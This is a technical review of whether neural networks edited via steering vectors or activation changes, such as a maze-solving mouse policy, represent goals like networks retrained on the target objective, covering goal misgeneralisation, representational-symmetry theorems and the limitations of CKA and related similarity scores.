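# Comparing the internals of edited neural networks with those of networks retrained on the target objective

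## Original, edited and retrained networks: the question

Engineers can change what a trained neural network does by retraining it, or training a new one, on the objective they now want. They can also edit the network by directly changing some of the numbers inside it, without such training. An edited network and a retrained one may behave alike but work differently inside. The main question is whether they represent their goals in the same way. If they don't, the changed behaviour is not enough to show that the edit changed the network's goal.

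Few experiments on goals have compared edited networks with retrained ones. Most of the evidence comes from related work on unlearning (changing a trained network so that it acts as if it had never been trained on certain data), steering language models, and implanting facts in them. Applying each of these results to goals requires a separate argument.

### Layers, weights and edits

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a large set of stored numbers called weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result on. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, which vary with the input. The weights stay fixed until someone changes them. A representation is the pattern of activations a layer uses to encode its inputs.

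Training adjusts a network's weights a little at a time so that the network does better on some objective, such as predicting the next word or collecting reward in a game. Training from scratch starts with random weights, while fine-tuning starts with the weights of an already trained network and continues training with new data or a new reward.

An activation edit changes the activations at some layer while the network runs and leaves the weights alone. A common form adds a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to the layer's output. A weight edit makes a one-time, lasting change to chosen weights. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) writes steering as h → h + δh, where h stands for the activations, and fine-tuning as W → W + δW, where W stands for the weights. A weight edit has the same form as fine-tuning, but its δW comes from a finding about which weights do what, while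 fine-tuning gets δW from training on the new objective. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) instead sorts interventions by what they act on (inputs, activations, representations or parameters) and lists fine-tuning alongside steering. But if a retrained network is to serve as the standard for judging an edit, the edit should not come from the same training.

The original network is the trained network before anyone edits or retrains it. The target objective is the goal the edit is meant to give it. The edited network is the original after the edit, and a retrained network is one trained on the target objective, either from scratch or by fine-tuning the original.

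### A network that solves mazes

A small network that moves a mouse through a maze is a convenient example. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) modified a maze game from Procgen, a suite of randomly generated video games. In the standard game, a piece of cheese lies at a random spot and the agent learns to navigate to it. In the modified version, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. Agents trained on this version still went to the corner when the cheese was placed elsewhere. They kept their skill at getting through mazes but used it to reach the wrong place, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

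The group trained fifteen maze networks of this kind, placing the cheese at random within the top-right n × n squares for network n. Two years later, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of the n = 5 network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters across an image). It takes a picture of the maze as input and outputs a probability for each of five actions, the four moves and staying put.

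When the cheese is outside its training region, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge at a "decision square". The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict the outcome 82.4% of the time from just three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line distance and number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. They infer that the network has more than one goal and that features of the maze help determine which one it pursues.

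A layer about halfway through the network outputs 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze, for 32,768 activations in all. The researchers picked out by eye eleven channels whose high values sat where the cheese was. To test whether the rest of the network uses these channels, they ran it on two mazes, copied the eleven channels' activations from the second run into the first, and checked whether the most probable action at the decision square changed. Over 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure would have been close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's location, so they must carry a little more information.

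A further check gave weaker evidence. The average change in action probabilities, over every free square of 30 mazes, was 1.26% when the copied activations came from a maze with the cheese in a random place, 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place, and about 0.6% or less when the researchers copied eleven other randomly chosen channels. They concede that this effect is somewhat weaker than their hypothesis would predict. However, averaging over all squares dilutes the effect at the few squares where the network has a real choice.

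A goal representation is the part of a representation that encodes what the network is pursuing and that later computation uses to choose actions. The eleven channels arguably qualify, since they track the cheese and the network's choices depend on them. It is still disputed whether editing them changes a goal or only a belief about where the cheese is.

Mini and colleagues then edited the network by setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid point corresponding to a target square they chose. The network often went there instead of to the cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to the target, which makes short and long paths comparable. In 13 × 13 mazes with the cheese removed, this measure averaged 0.647 over all squares when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven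 channels. These per-step figures make the edit look somewhat more effective than it is. At 0.695 per step, the network has less than a 3% chance of following a ten-step path without a stray move, although it can come back after straying.

Squares far from the route to the corner remained hard to reach. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they did not find. This seems right, because moving the cheese changes the input and so affects every circuit that responds to cheese, while the edit affects only what is downstream of eleven channels.

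They also tried steering vectors. The "cheese vector" is the difference between the layer's activations with the cheese present and with it absent. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, and in many mazes, though not all, had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. Adding it had no noticeable effect. A "top-right vector", built from a maze with an open path to the extreme corner, drew the network towards the corner when added, but subtracting it did not push the network away. These asymmetries are hard to reconcile with the idea that a goal can be either strengthened or weakened by adding or subtracting a vector.

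### What a retrained counterpart would be

The natural counterpart to an edited network depends on the target objective. If the objective is to reach the cheese wherever it is, the counterpart is a network trained with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze, as in the standard Procgen game. Training with the cheese in a somewhat larger corner region would not be enough. When Langosco and colleagues widened the region step by step, performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agent kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. A newer version of the game, described in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), would allow a cleaner experiment because it keeps the maze size fixed and can fully randomise the cheese's position. The maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) would be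 better still, since their goal is an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, and researchers can change the target objective by rewarding a different object.

This objective lacks a working edit. Adding the cheese vector should have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly, but it did not.

A better pair of networks exists for the opposite objective, going to the corner and ignoring the cheese. The edited network is the n = 5 network with the cheese vector subtracted and the top-right vector added; Mini and colleagues found that the two effects combine. The retrained network is the n = 1 network, which was trained from scratch with the cheese always in the corner square and did not pursue cheese placed outside the top-right region. Mini and colleagues compared the behaviour of thirteen of the fifteen sister networks by fitting the same three-distance prediction to each,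 and found broadly similar patterns, but they did not extend their study of the channels to the sisters.

One could also fine-tune the n = 5 network itself, which would give a different counterpart from the one trained from scratch. Even networks trained the same way from different random seeds will differ somewhat internally.

The closest thing to a direct comparison between editing a network and retraining it on an objective comes from a small navigation task. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small network to cross a grid with two routes to the same destination. The trained network took the upper route 43% of the time. They then increased its preference for that route in two ways, by fine-tuning 484 parameters and by adding a fixed offset of 32 numbers to its activations. They scaled both changes to the same budget, a limit on how far the new action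 probabilities could depart from the old. The fine-tuned network took the upper route with probability 0.83 and the steered one with probability 0.80, a gap no larger than the spread between repeated runs.

This is a borderline edit, because the weights stay frozen but the offset comes from a gradient step on the new objective, which is a form of training. The two methods also don't always produce similar behaviour. In a football game, at a similar budget, the steered team completed about 30 passes a match and the fine-tuned team about 5. Still, the grid result shows how similar their behaviour can be. Poupart and colleagues compared only behaviour, and they warn that a behavioural effect does not by itself establish a mechanistic interpretation of the vector. These figures don't show whether the 32 numbers have the same effect inside the network as the 484.

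### Why equal behaviour leaves the matter open

An edited and a retrained maze network may still have different goals even if they take the same action at every square of every tested maze, provided those goals coincide in the tested mazes. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. An observer could not have told from its behaviour in training whether it had learned to seek the colour or the shape.

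The same can happen within a single agent. In CoinRun, another Procgen game, the coin was always next to the wall at the right end of the level during training. The component that chooses actions had learned to move right, and the agent kept going through the wall whenever the researchers made it permeable. The component that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The two components had trained together on the same reward but learned different substitutes for the coin.

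More tests narrow the gap. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that an observer who can design the environments could in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour, if among other things the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly. The maze network meets neither condition. An agent may also miss a target either because it is not pursuing it or because it cannot get there. A summary score can also hide much of what an agent does. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in a grid and had a language model navigate to a goal square. The model succeeded in 98.9% of runs, and in 17% of them it also picked up the key.

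So it is worth looking inside the networks, but differences found there are limited evidence about their goals. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out that two systems directed towards cheese may look the same and yet be built in radically different ways. If the same goal can be implemented in many ways, numerical differences between two networks do not show that their goals differ. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the raw weights could not tell which task a network had learned. This experiment is weaker than their argument, because sorting points into two groups is hardly the pursuit of a goal, and networks that compute the same thing can have very different raw weights. But the argument holds without the experiment.

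### Two comparisons

The question therefore has two parts. The first is whether the edited and retrained networks represent their goal in the same way when given the same inputs. The second is what the edit and the retraining each changed in the original network, and whether those changes are alike.

The comparison between edited and retrained networks is easy to misread without the original network as a baseline. The edit to channel 55 changes one of 32,768 activations at one layer. On the same input, the activations in earlier layers are unchanged, and many in later layers may barely change. A network fine-tuned from the same original starts with the original's weights, so the edited and fine-tuned networks could look very similar simply because both still resemble the original, even if they differ only in how they represent the goal. In a network trained from scratch, channel 55 may have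 nothing to do with cheese, so the network may differ from the edited one, and just as much from the original, for reasons unrelated to goals.

Existing studies of goals cover parts of this design. The Craftax study *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* tried to reproduce the maze result in a 5-million-parameter agent that plays a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. Redirecting the agent with probes (small classifiers trained to read a variable from activations) had little success. Fine-tuning only a few weights worked better, and identified small sets of weights that determine which rewards the agent maximises. But fine-tuning a few weights is still retraining, so the study has an original and a retrained network but no edit that works well enough to compare with them.

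*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) studies language models and defines a goal more strictly than the maze work did, as an internal state that forms before the action, can produce different actions in different settings, and lasts while the action is under way. The researchers looked for such states in a model writing programs with several sub-tasks, and found them in the outputs of certain attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another. Swapping what 250 of these heads took from the task description made the model carry out a different sub-task about 94% of the time. Cutting a smaller set of 122 heads off from the task did little harm, so the encoding is redundant, much as it was in the maze network. The researchers also used the heads to read out the intentions of a model that others had fine-tuned on risky financial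 advice, and the readouts differed from the original model's before either model had begun its answer. This compares a retrained network with its original on something like a goal, but it rests on a handful of examples and doesn't include an edited model.

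## When equal behaviour forces equal internals, and when it does not

Mathematically, equal behaviour limits how much two networks' internals can differ, but it does not always make them equal. The strength of this limit depends mostly on what selected the networks' weights. If equal behaviour guaranteed equal internals, nobody would need to look inside the edited network, and if it put no limit on them, finding a difference there would mean very little.

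### The same outputs from different hidden layers

The simplest example is a two-layer network with no non-linear function. The network multiplies an input x by a matrix W1 to get a hidden vector h = W1x, then multiplies h by a matrix W2 to get the output. If we replace W1 by QW1 and W2 by W2Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the output becomes W2Q⁻¹QW1x. Since Q⁻¹Q cancels, this equals the original output W2W1x for every input, but the hidden vector has changed from h to Qh.

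Let W1 and W2 both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so that the network copies its input, and let Q = diag(3,1), which triples the first coordinate. The new second layer then divides that coordinate by three.

| Input | Hidden vector before | Hidden vector after | Output in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (1,0) | (3,0) | (1,0) |
| (0,1) | (0,1) | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | (3,1) | (1,1) |

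The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. From the first network to the second, the cosine between the hidden vectors of (0,1) and (1,1) falls from 0.71 to 0.32, while the cosine between those of (1,0) and (1,1) rises from 0.71 to 0.95. The two networks compute exactly the same function, even though comparing their hidden layers might suggest that the second relies more on the first coordinate.

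Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom goes in two-layer linear networks. They derived a formula for every pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest possible training error, and described each solution's hidden layer by its representational similarity matrix, a table of the inner products between the hidden vectors of every pair of inputs. General solutions can have almost any such table. In a task where the network had to place items in a hierarchy, they could pick a solution that performed perfectly even though its hidden vectors, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant.

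This freedom nearly disappears if the sum of the squared weights must also be as small as possible. The table is then unique, and the hidden vectors can only be rotated or reflected, which changes no length or angle. The two identity matrices above have a sum of 4, the minimum for a network that copies two numbers, and the change by Q raises it to 11.1. Any other copying network with a sum of 4 is a rotation or reflection of the original, so its cosine is also 0.71.

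Braun and colleagues also considered solutions that minimise the squared hidden activations plus the squared second-layer weights. These have a unique table too, but usually a different one. For the three inputs above, the cosine between the hidden vectors of (0,1) and (1,1) is 0.61. So two networks that compute the same function can differ in which inputs they represent as similar, even if each is a minimal solution, because they minimise different quantities.

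### Which pressures narrow the choice

Braun and colleagues then asked what might lead a network to one of the constrained solutions. Doing well on new data does not, because the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset still include ones with almost arbitrary hidden layers. Robustness to input noise does not either, because such noise passes through the product W2W1, which Q does not change.

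Noise in the weights is different because it affects W1 and W2 separately. For suitably scaled noise, the expected error grows with the squared hidden activations plus the squared second-layer weights, the same sum as before. Over the three inputs in the example, this sum is 6 for the original network and 21.1 after the change by Q, while the lowest possible value is about 5.5. The two networks behave identically without noise, but small random changes to the weights would cause much more error in the second. Robustness to weight noise does force a network to organise its hidden layer around the task.

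When Braun and colleagues moved networks at random among solutions computing the same function, the correlation between the networks' similarity tables fluctuated unpredictably for unconstrained networks but stayed fixed for constrained ones. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start of such a walk soon stopped working, although the network's outputs had not changed. A probe fitted to one network can therefore fail on another that computes the same function.

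Non-linear networks have similar freedom. The same group trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted class of every training image to stay the same. This requirement is looser than keeping the outputs identical, but the group also produced hidden layers unrelated to the task using only changes that preserve the outputs exactly.

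*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways to change the hidden layer of a one-hidden-layer network without changing its output. A broad class of these changes can be reduced to adding, duplicating and rescaling features. For example, a new neuron can be added without affecting the output if its outgoing weights are zero.

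The researchers used XOR as their example, the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Training from random starting weights produced six different two-neuron solutions, which fall into two families with nearly uncorrelated similarity tables. The researchers took a network from one family and added a neuron from the other, with its outgoing weights set to zero. Duplicating and amplifying this neuron moved the network's similarity table towards that of the other family without changing any outputs.

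A wider network can have a greater range of tables while computing the same function, up to a limit that does not depend on the function. If the comparison uses few inputs relative to their dimension, as is common with images, a wide enough network can have a table that correlates almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any reference table. Theiss and colleagues also show that choosing the smallest weights makes the table unique again, under conditions that all six XOR solutions meet. Their results cover only networks with one hidden layer. They do not claim to have found every change that preserves a function, and any they missed would only widen the range of possible tables.

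### Training applies a pressure that an edit does not

None of these studies edited a network to change its goal, so any conclusion about edits is an inference from them. Ordinary training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which should favour the constrained solutions. Training may also favour some solutions without an explicit penalty. Braun and colleagues assume no particular training method, but note that their results fit this idea.

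*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) proves a strong version of that hypothesis for deep linear networks. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, updates the weights using small random batches of data, and this randomness acts, to a first approximation, as a penalty on large gradients. Most lowest-error solutions have hidden layers that do not match one another, but the hidden layers of those that also minimise this penalty all match up to rotation and overall scale. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports an experiment in which two deep linear networks, trained independently on randomly transformed digit images, ended up aligned at every pair of layers.

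One thing that breaks the result is training by gradient flow, an idealised method with infinitely small steps and no randomness. Gradient flow never changes the quantity W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ, so the final weights depend on the starting ones. In the copying example, this quantity is zero for the original network, but its top-left entry is about −8.9 after the change by Q, so gradient flow can't undo that change however long it runs.

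Transforming the targets also breaks the match, although transforming the inputs does not. Transforming the targets is closer to changing goals, where the original and retrained networks were trained on different objectives, so one should not expect those two networks to share hidden layers even in this idealised setting. Weight decay can also break the match between networks that received differently transformed inputs. Ziyin and Chuang acknowledge that real networks are far from the ideal, with a measured alignment of around 0.2 where their theorem gives 1.

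Some evidence from non-linear networks suggests that training narrows the choice of internal solutions. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to keep a running total of whichever of two noisy signals a cue selected. They used ten random seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. All the networks learned the same kind of solution, storing the total as a position along a line of nearly stable states. Linear regression could predict one network's activity from another's almost perfectly.

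The researchers then trained more networks on the task with an added penalty for resembling the earlier ones. These also solved the task, but their activity oscillated and never settled along such a line, and the cue was harder to decode from it linearly. Across the tasks in the study, the unusual networks sometimes did better than the standard ones in difficult conditions outside the training range. Ordinary training had therefore failed to find other solutions that were not necessarily worse.

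An edit could well end up at one of these other solutions. People choose an edit for its effect on behaviour, and nothing pushes the whole network towards small weights or small gradients for the target objective. Some editing methods do keep the change small, but the smallest change to the original network is not in general the smallest-weight solution to the new problem. The edited network also keeps most of the original's weights, which training on the old objective shaped. Its internals will therefore probably differ somewhat from those of a network trained from scratch on the target objective, even if the edit works perfectly.

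A fine-tuned network falls in between. The pressure is present, but a short run of fine-tuning gives it little time to act.

### When equal behaviour does force a match

The opposing case starts from the contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins proposed informally in 2024. According to this principle, the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so the more alike any two networks that succeed should be. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns this into theorems and defines two kinds of match between networks A and B.

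Networks A and B are weakly aligned at a layer if multiplying A's activations by a fixed matrix and adding a constant vector gives B's activations for every input in the task, without mapping any two distinct activation vectors of A to the same vector. They are strongly aligned if each unit in A has its own counterpart in B whose activation is the same up to rescaling. Both definitions use activations before the layer's non-linear function.

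By these definitions, the two copying networks in the table above are both weakly and strongly aligned, because Q only rescaled a unit. If Q had been a 45-degree rotation, every cosine would have stayed the same, but the units would no longer have matched. Conversely, duplicating units distorts a similarity table, and scores such as CKA that depend on similar information, without changing the set of distinct units. Similarity tables and unit-by-unit alignment therefore measure different things, which removes part of the apparent conflict with Braun and colleagues.

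Yamins and Nayebi's first theorem is that weak alignment at two neighbouring layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, for every unit the task uses. The argument is easiest to follow for ReLU, a non-linear function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each ReLU unit puts a kink in the next layer's activations along the boundary where its input passes zero. Multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant cannot create a kink, and cannot remove one if the map keeps distinct vectors distinct. So if the networks are weakly aligned on both sides of the ReLU, their kinks must be in the same places, and two units with the same boundary are multiples of each other.

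A unit counts as used if the task's inputs fall on both sides of its boundary and the next layer gives it a non-zero weight. A task's difficulty can then be measured by m, the smallest number of used units with which a layer can reach a given level of performance. If the layer has d units, at least a fraction m/d of them must match. For example, if the task needs 96 units in a layer of 128, at least three quarters of the layer's units must match.

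The other main theorem assumes only that the two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer and that every layer being compared is minimal, which roughly means that no unit's contribution is redundant given the others. The layer before the last must then be strongly aligned, and so must each earlier layer in turn. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. The reasoning is that a real disagreement in an early layer passes through non-linear functions that later layers cannot undo, so it eventually reaches the output. Exceptions occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights.

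Identical outputs are a special case of weak alignment at the last layer, so for minimal networks doing hard tasks, equal behaviour forces equal internals. Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version for networks that agree only approximately. Their bound on the squared error at an earlier layer is the squared error at the output multiplied by a factor for each layer back. If each layer could double an error, the bound four layers back would be 256 times the squared error at the output. They have not calculated these factors for real architectures, so nobody knows how close two networks' outputs must be for the theorem to guarantee anything useful about their early layers.

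In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Weak alignment spreads back through this stream, but strong alignment applies only to parts inside the blocks, so individual coordinates of the stream need not match. Steering vectors usually act on the residual stream, so comparing networks there coordinate by coordinate could show a mismatch even if they fully satisfy the theory.

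### Whether an edited network meets the conditions

It is unclear whether even ordinary trained networks are minimal. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that the share of a layer that the task requires is probably moderate or high in practice, since making language models larger keeps improving their predictions, but they list minimality among the assumptions still to be tested. Theiss and colleagues object that contravariance need not hold for networks with spare capacity unless something else constrains them. If builders enlarge their networks as tasks get harder, the range of possible solutions may not shrink.

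The objection seems especially strong against zippering. The gains from size suggest that added units contribute something on average, which supports applying the theorem about neighbouring layers. Zippering requires the much stronger property that layers have no redundant units. The maze network does not look minimal in this sense, since it probably has several circuits that respond to the cheese.

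Editing can also break the theorem's conditions. Suppose the target objective is to go to the corner and ignore the cheese, and an edit suppresses the cheese signal halfway through the network. The earlier layers still compute where the cheese is. If the suppression is complete, that computation no longer affects the output, so the units devoted to it are redundant and the network is not minimal for its new task. If the suppression is incomplete, the cheese will still influence some decisions, so the network will not behave exactly like one that ignores cheese. Either way, the theorem does not guarantee that the edited network's internals exactly match those of a retrained one. This argument extrapolates from the theorem's conditions, and no one has tested it on the maze networks. It applies most clearly to edits that suppress a goal. An edit that redirected the existing machinery to a new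 target might leave much less unused computation.

The theory suggests a check that researchers could run before examining the edit itself. An activation edit leaves earlier layers unchanged, so if the edited and retrained networks gave identical outputs and both were minimal, zippering would require the retrained network to match the original network in those layers, unit by unit. A clear mismatch would mean that at least one of these conditions had failed, and that equal behaviour therefore did not guarantee equal internals.

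Weak alignment is also a poor test for some edits. Adding the same steering vector to a layer on every input shifts all its activations by a constant, which the definition of weak alignment allows. At that layer, the edited network is therefore weakly aligned with the retrained one exactly when the original is. Fixing one activation at a set value, as in the channel 55 experiment, is different because it erases whatever information that activation carried, though other channels may carry the same information.

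### What agreement on tests leaves open

Nobody can verify that two large networks give exactly the same output on every input, so researchers compare outputs on a test set. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reviews both functional measures, which compare outputs, and representational measures, which compare internals. It concludes that one generally cannot expect the two to correlate.

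Two networks can produce similar outputs from dissimilar representations. If their outputs differ substantially, however, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. This exception matters for editing, because an edit to the final layer could change behaviour completely while leaving every earlier layer identical to the original's. A high similarity score computed on those earlier layers could not then be used to tell whether the edit had worked.

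Klabunde and colleagues also warn that two networks may agree on a test set because its inputs are easy, but differ on unfamiliar ones. If the copying network had a third input coordinate that was zero in every test, the weights attached to that coordinate would not affect any result. One network could ignore the coordinate and another could multiply it by a thousand, and their scores would be identical. Adding more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference. For an edited maze network, the untested input might be a maze with a second piece of cheese or an object of a new colour. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems also guarantee a match only over the inputs that make up the task.

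The standard of agreement matters as much as the choice of inputs. Two maze networks might have the same success rate, choose the same most probable action at each square, or assign the same probability to every action, and each standard is stricter than the last. The digit classifier with elephants in its hidden layer only had to give the same top answer on each training image, which is like the second standard. Studies of edits often report something weaker still, such as an average success rate or the probability of taking one route. The alignment theorems do not apply to such figures, so the close match that Poupart and colleagues measured on their grid puts almost no constraint on the hidden layers of the two networks.

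## Similarity scores: CKA and its relatives

Hidden layers are harder to compare than outputs because unit 7 in one network may have nothing to do with unit 7 in another. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by comparing how each layer arranges the same inputs relative to one another. Kornblith and colleagues brought it to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), and it has since become the usual choice. Scores run from 0 to 1, but they can mislead as a test of edits. The score can stay near 1 when a network's goal has changed, and it can fall close to 0 after changes that don't affect what the network computes.

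### How CKA works

Run both networks on the same n inputs and record the activations of one layer in each. This gives a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and a table Y for the other network, which may have a different number of columns. Subtract each column's mean, so that every unit averages zero over the inputs. Then compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. These are n × n tables whose entry for inputs i and j is the inner product of the two activation vectors. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

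CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The formula ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) gives the same number, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This form is often easier to reason about because XᵀY contains the covariances between the two networks' units, multiplied by n. This version is called linear CKA, and others replace the inner product with a different measure of closeness, such as the RBF kernel, which decreases as two points move apart.

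The two copying networks from the previous section, the second of which triples the first hidden coordinate, make a small example. After centring, the entries of K and L, in ninths, are:

| Pair of inputs | K, original network | L, first coordinate tripled |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) with itself | 5 | 13 |
| (0,1) with itself | 5 | 37 |
| (1,1) with itself | 2 | 10 |
| (1,0) and (0,1) | −4 | −20 |
| (1,0) and (1,1) | −1 | 7 |
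| (0,1) and (1,1) | −1 | −17 |

Each of the last three rows counts twice because the tables are symmetric. The products then sum to 450 and the two sets of squares sum to 90 and 3,114, so CKA is 450/√(90 × 3,114), or 0.85.

If the second network's hidden vectors had been a rotation or reflection of the first's, every inner product would have been the same and the score would have been 1. Multiplying all the activations by one number doesn't change the score, because the factor cancels in the division. Adding the same vector to all of them has no effect either, because centring removes it. CKA is deliberately sensitive to stretching one coordinate. Kornblith and colleagues argued against scores that ignore every invertible linear change, because such scores cannot distinguish between any two layers with at least as many units as there are inputs.

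### What the other scores measure

Procrustes distance is the gap, ‖XQ − Y‖, that remains between two tables of activations, X and Y, after applying the rotation or reflection Q that brings X closest to Y. In its plain form, it is affected by both scaling and constant shifts, as Klabunde and colleagues set out. If the original network's activations average zero and an edit adds a vector v to all n of them, the distance between original and edited is √n times the length of v. But if researchers centre both tables first, Procrustes distance cannot detect this edit, just as CKA cannot.

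Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, builds a table for each network of the dissimilarities between its activations on different inputs, then correlates the two tables. The choice of dissimilarity measure determines which changes to the activations can affect the result. One minus the correlation between two activation vectors can change when the axes rotate, but squared Euclidean distance does not change under rotation or a constant shift. With squared Euclidean distance and suitable centring, RSA is closely related to CKA.

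Nearest-neighbour scores measure only which inputs lie close together. For each input, the score is the number of its k nearest neighbours that the two networks share, divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists. With k = 10 and five shared neighbours, that is 5/15. A hybrid called CKNNA computes CKA using only pairs of inputs that are mutual near neighbours in both networks. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used it in *RL's Razor* to compare language models before and after fine-tuning on a new task, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating worked answers. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning gave a score of 0.94 and imitation 0.56, measured on Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the task. The choice of fine-tuning method can therefore affect how far a retrained network lies from the original, even before it is compared with an edited one.

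### Edits that CKA misses

If an edit adds the same steering vector to a layer's activations on every input, centring removes it. CKA between the original and edited networks at that layer is therefore exactly 1, however long the vector and however much it changes behaviour. The original and edited networks also have the same CKA score against a retrained network, so CKA at this layer can't show that the edit brought the network any closer to the retrained one. Without centring, the scores would change, and *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) gives this sensitivity to mean shifts as the reason for centring.

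CKA can fall sharply if the edit adds the vector on only some inputs, even though it shifts the activations on those inputs exactly as before. Suppose a layer has 512 uncorrelated components of variance 1, and the edit adds a vector on half of the inputs, chosen without regard to their activations. CKA between original and edited activations falls to 0.57 if the vector is half as long as a typical activation vector, and to 0.17 if it is equally long.

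Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived the general rule. If a fraction ρ of the inputs stay where they are and the rest move ever further in one direction, CKA between the old and new activations approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (squared length of the mean unmoved activation) / (mean squared length of all activations) × √(effective dimension).

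The effective dimension is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the principal directions. It equals the number of components if they all have the same variance, and is smaller if a few dominate. The limiting CKA score is often small, and is close to zero when only one input moves or only one stays fixed. A single distant input can therefore make two otherwise identical layers look unrelated.

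CKA may stay close to 1 even when the goal itself changes. Suppose a layer has d uncorrelated components of variance 1, one of which encodes the goal, and an edit replaces that component with an independent one of equal variance. With many inputs, and after dividing each product by n, XᵀY has d − 1 ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so its squared entries sum to d − 1. ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are both √d, so CKA = (d − 1)/d, which is 0.998 for d = 512. Most readers would take that score to mean "unchanged", even though the network could have lost its old goal entirely.

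CKA also weights each component by the square of its variance. Replacing the goal component would lower the score to 0.84 if it had ten times the variance of the others, but only to 0.99998 if it had a tenth of their variance. Davari and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which CKA was insensitive to the removal of low-variance directions even though a probe's accuracy fell significantly. Switching to Procrustes doesn't help much, because the corresponding similarity, on centred and rescaled activations, is also 511/512 when all components have equal variance.

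A more basic problem is that a corner-seeking network may encode its goal as a constant activation across mazes, or only in its weights. CKA compares activations, and centring removes any constant from them, so CKA can detect such a goal only through its effects on things that vary between inputs, such as the location of the current target.

CKA also does not measure how later layers use a representation. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that two tasks can have identical representations, and so a CKA of 1, while their training updates to the output layer have zero alignment. Since a goal representation is partly defined by its use in choosing actions, even a CKA of 1 would not establish that an edited network and a retrained one represent the same goal.

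### The direction of the shift

The information that centring throws away is easy to measure separately. Let m_O, m_E and m_R be the mean activations of the original, edited and retrained networks at one layer, over the same inputs. The cosine between the two shifts is

s = (m_E − m_O) · (m_R − m_O) / (‖m_E − m_O‖ ‖m_R − m_O‖).

The score s is 1 if the edit and the retraining moved the average activation in the same direction, 0 if the directions are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. If the edit adds a steering vector on every input, m_E − m_O is that vector, so s measures how far retraining moved the average activation along the direction the researchers picked by hand, divided by the total distance it moved.

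For example, suppose steering moves the mean by 3 units along one axis, and fine-tuning moves it by 3 along the same axis and 4 along another. Then the cosine is s = 9/(3 × 5) = 0.6. If neither changes anything else, CKA between any two of the three networks is 1. The lengths, 3 and 5, are worth reporting too, because the cosine doesn't depend on them.

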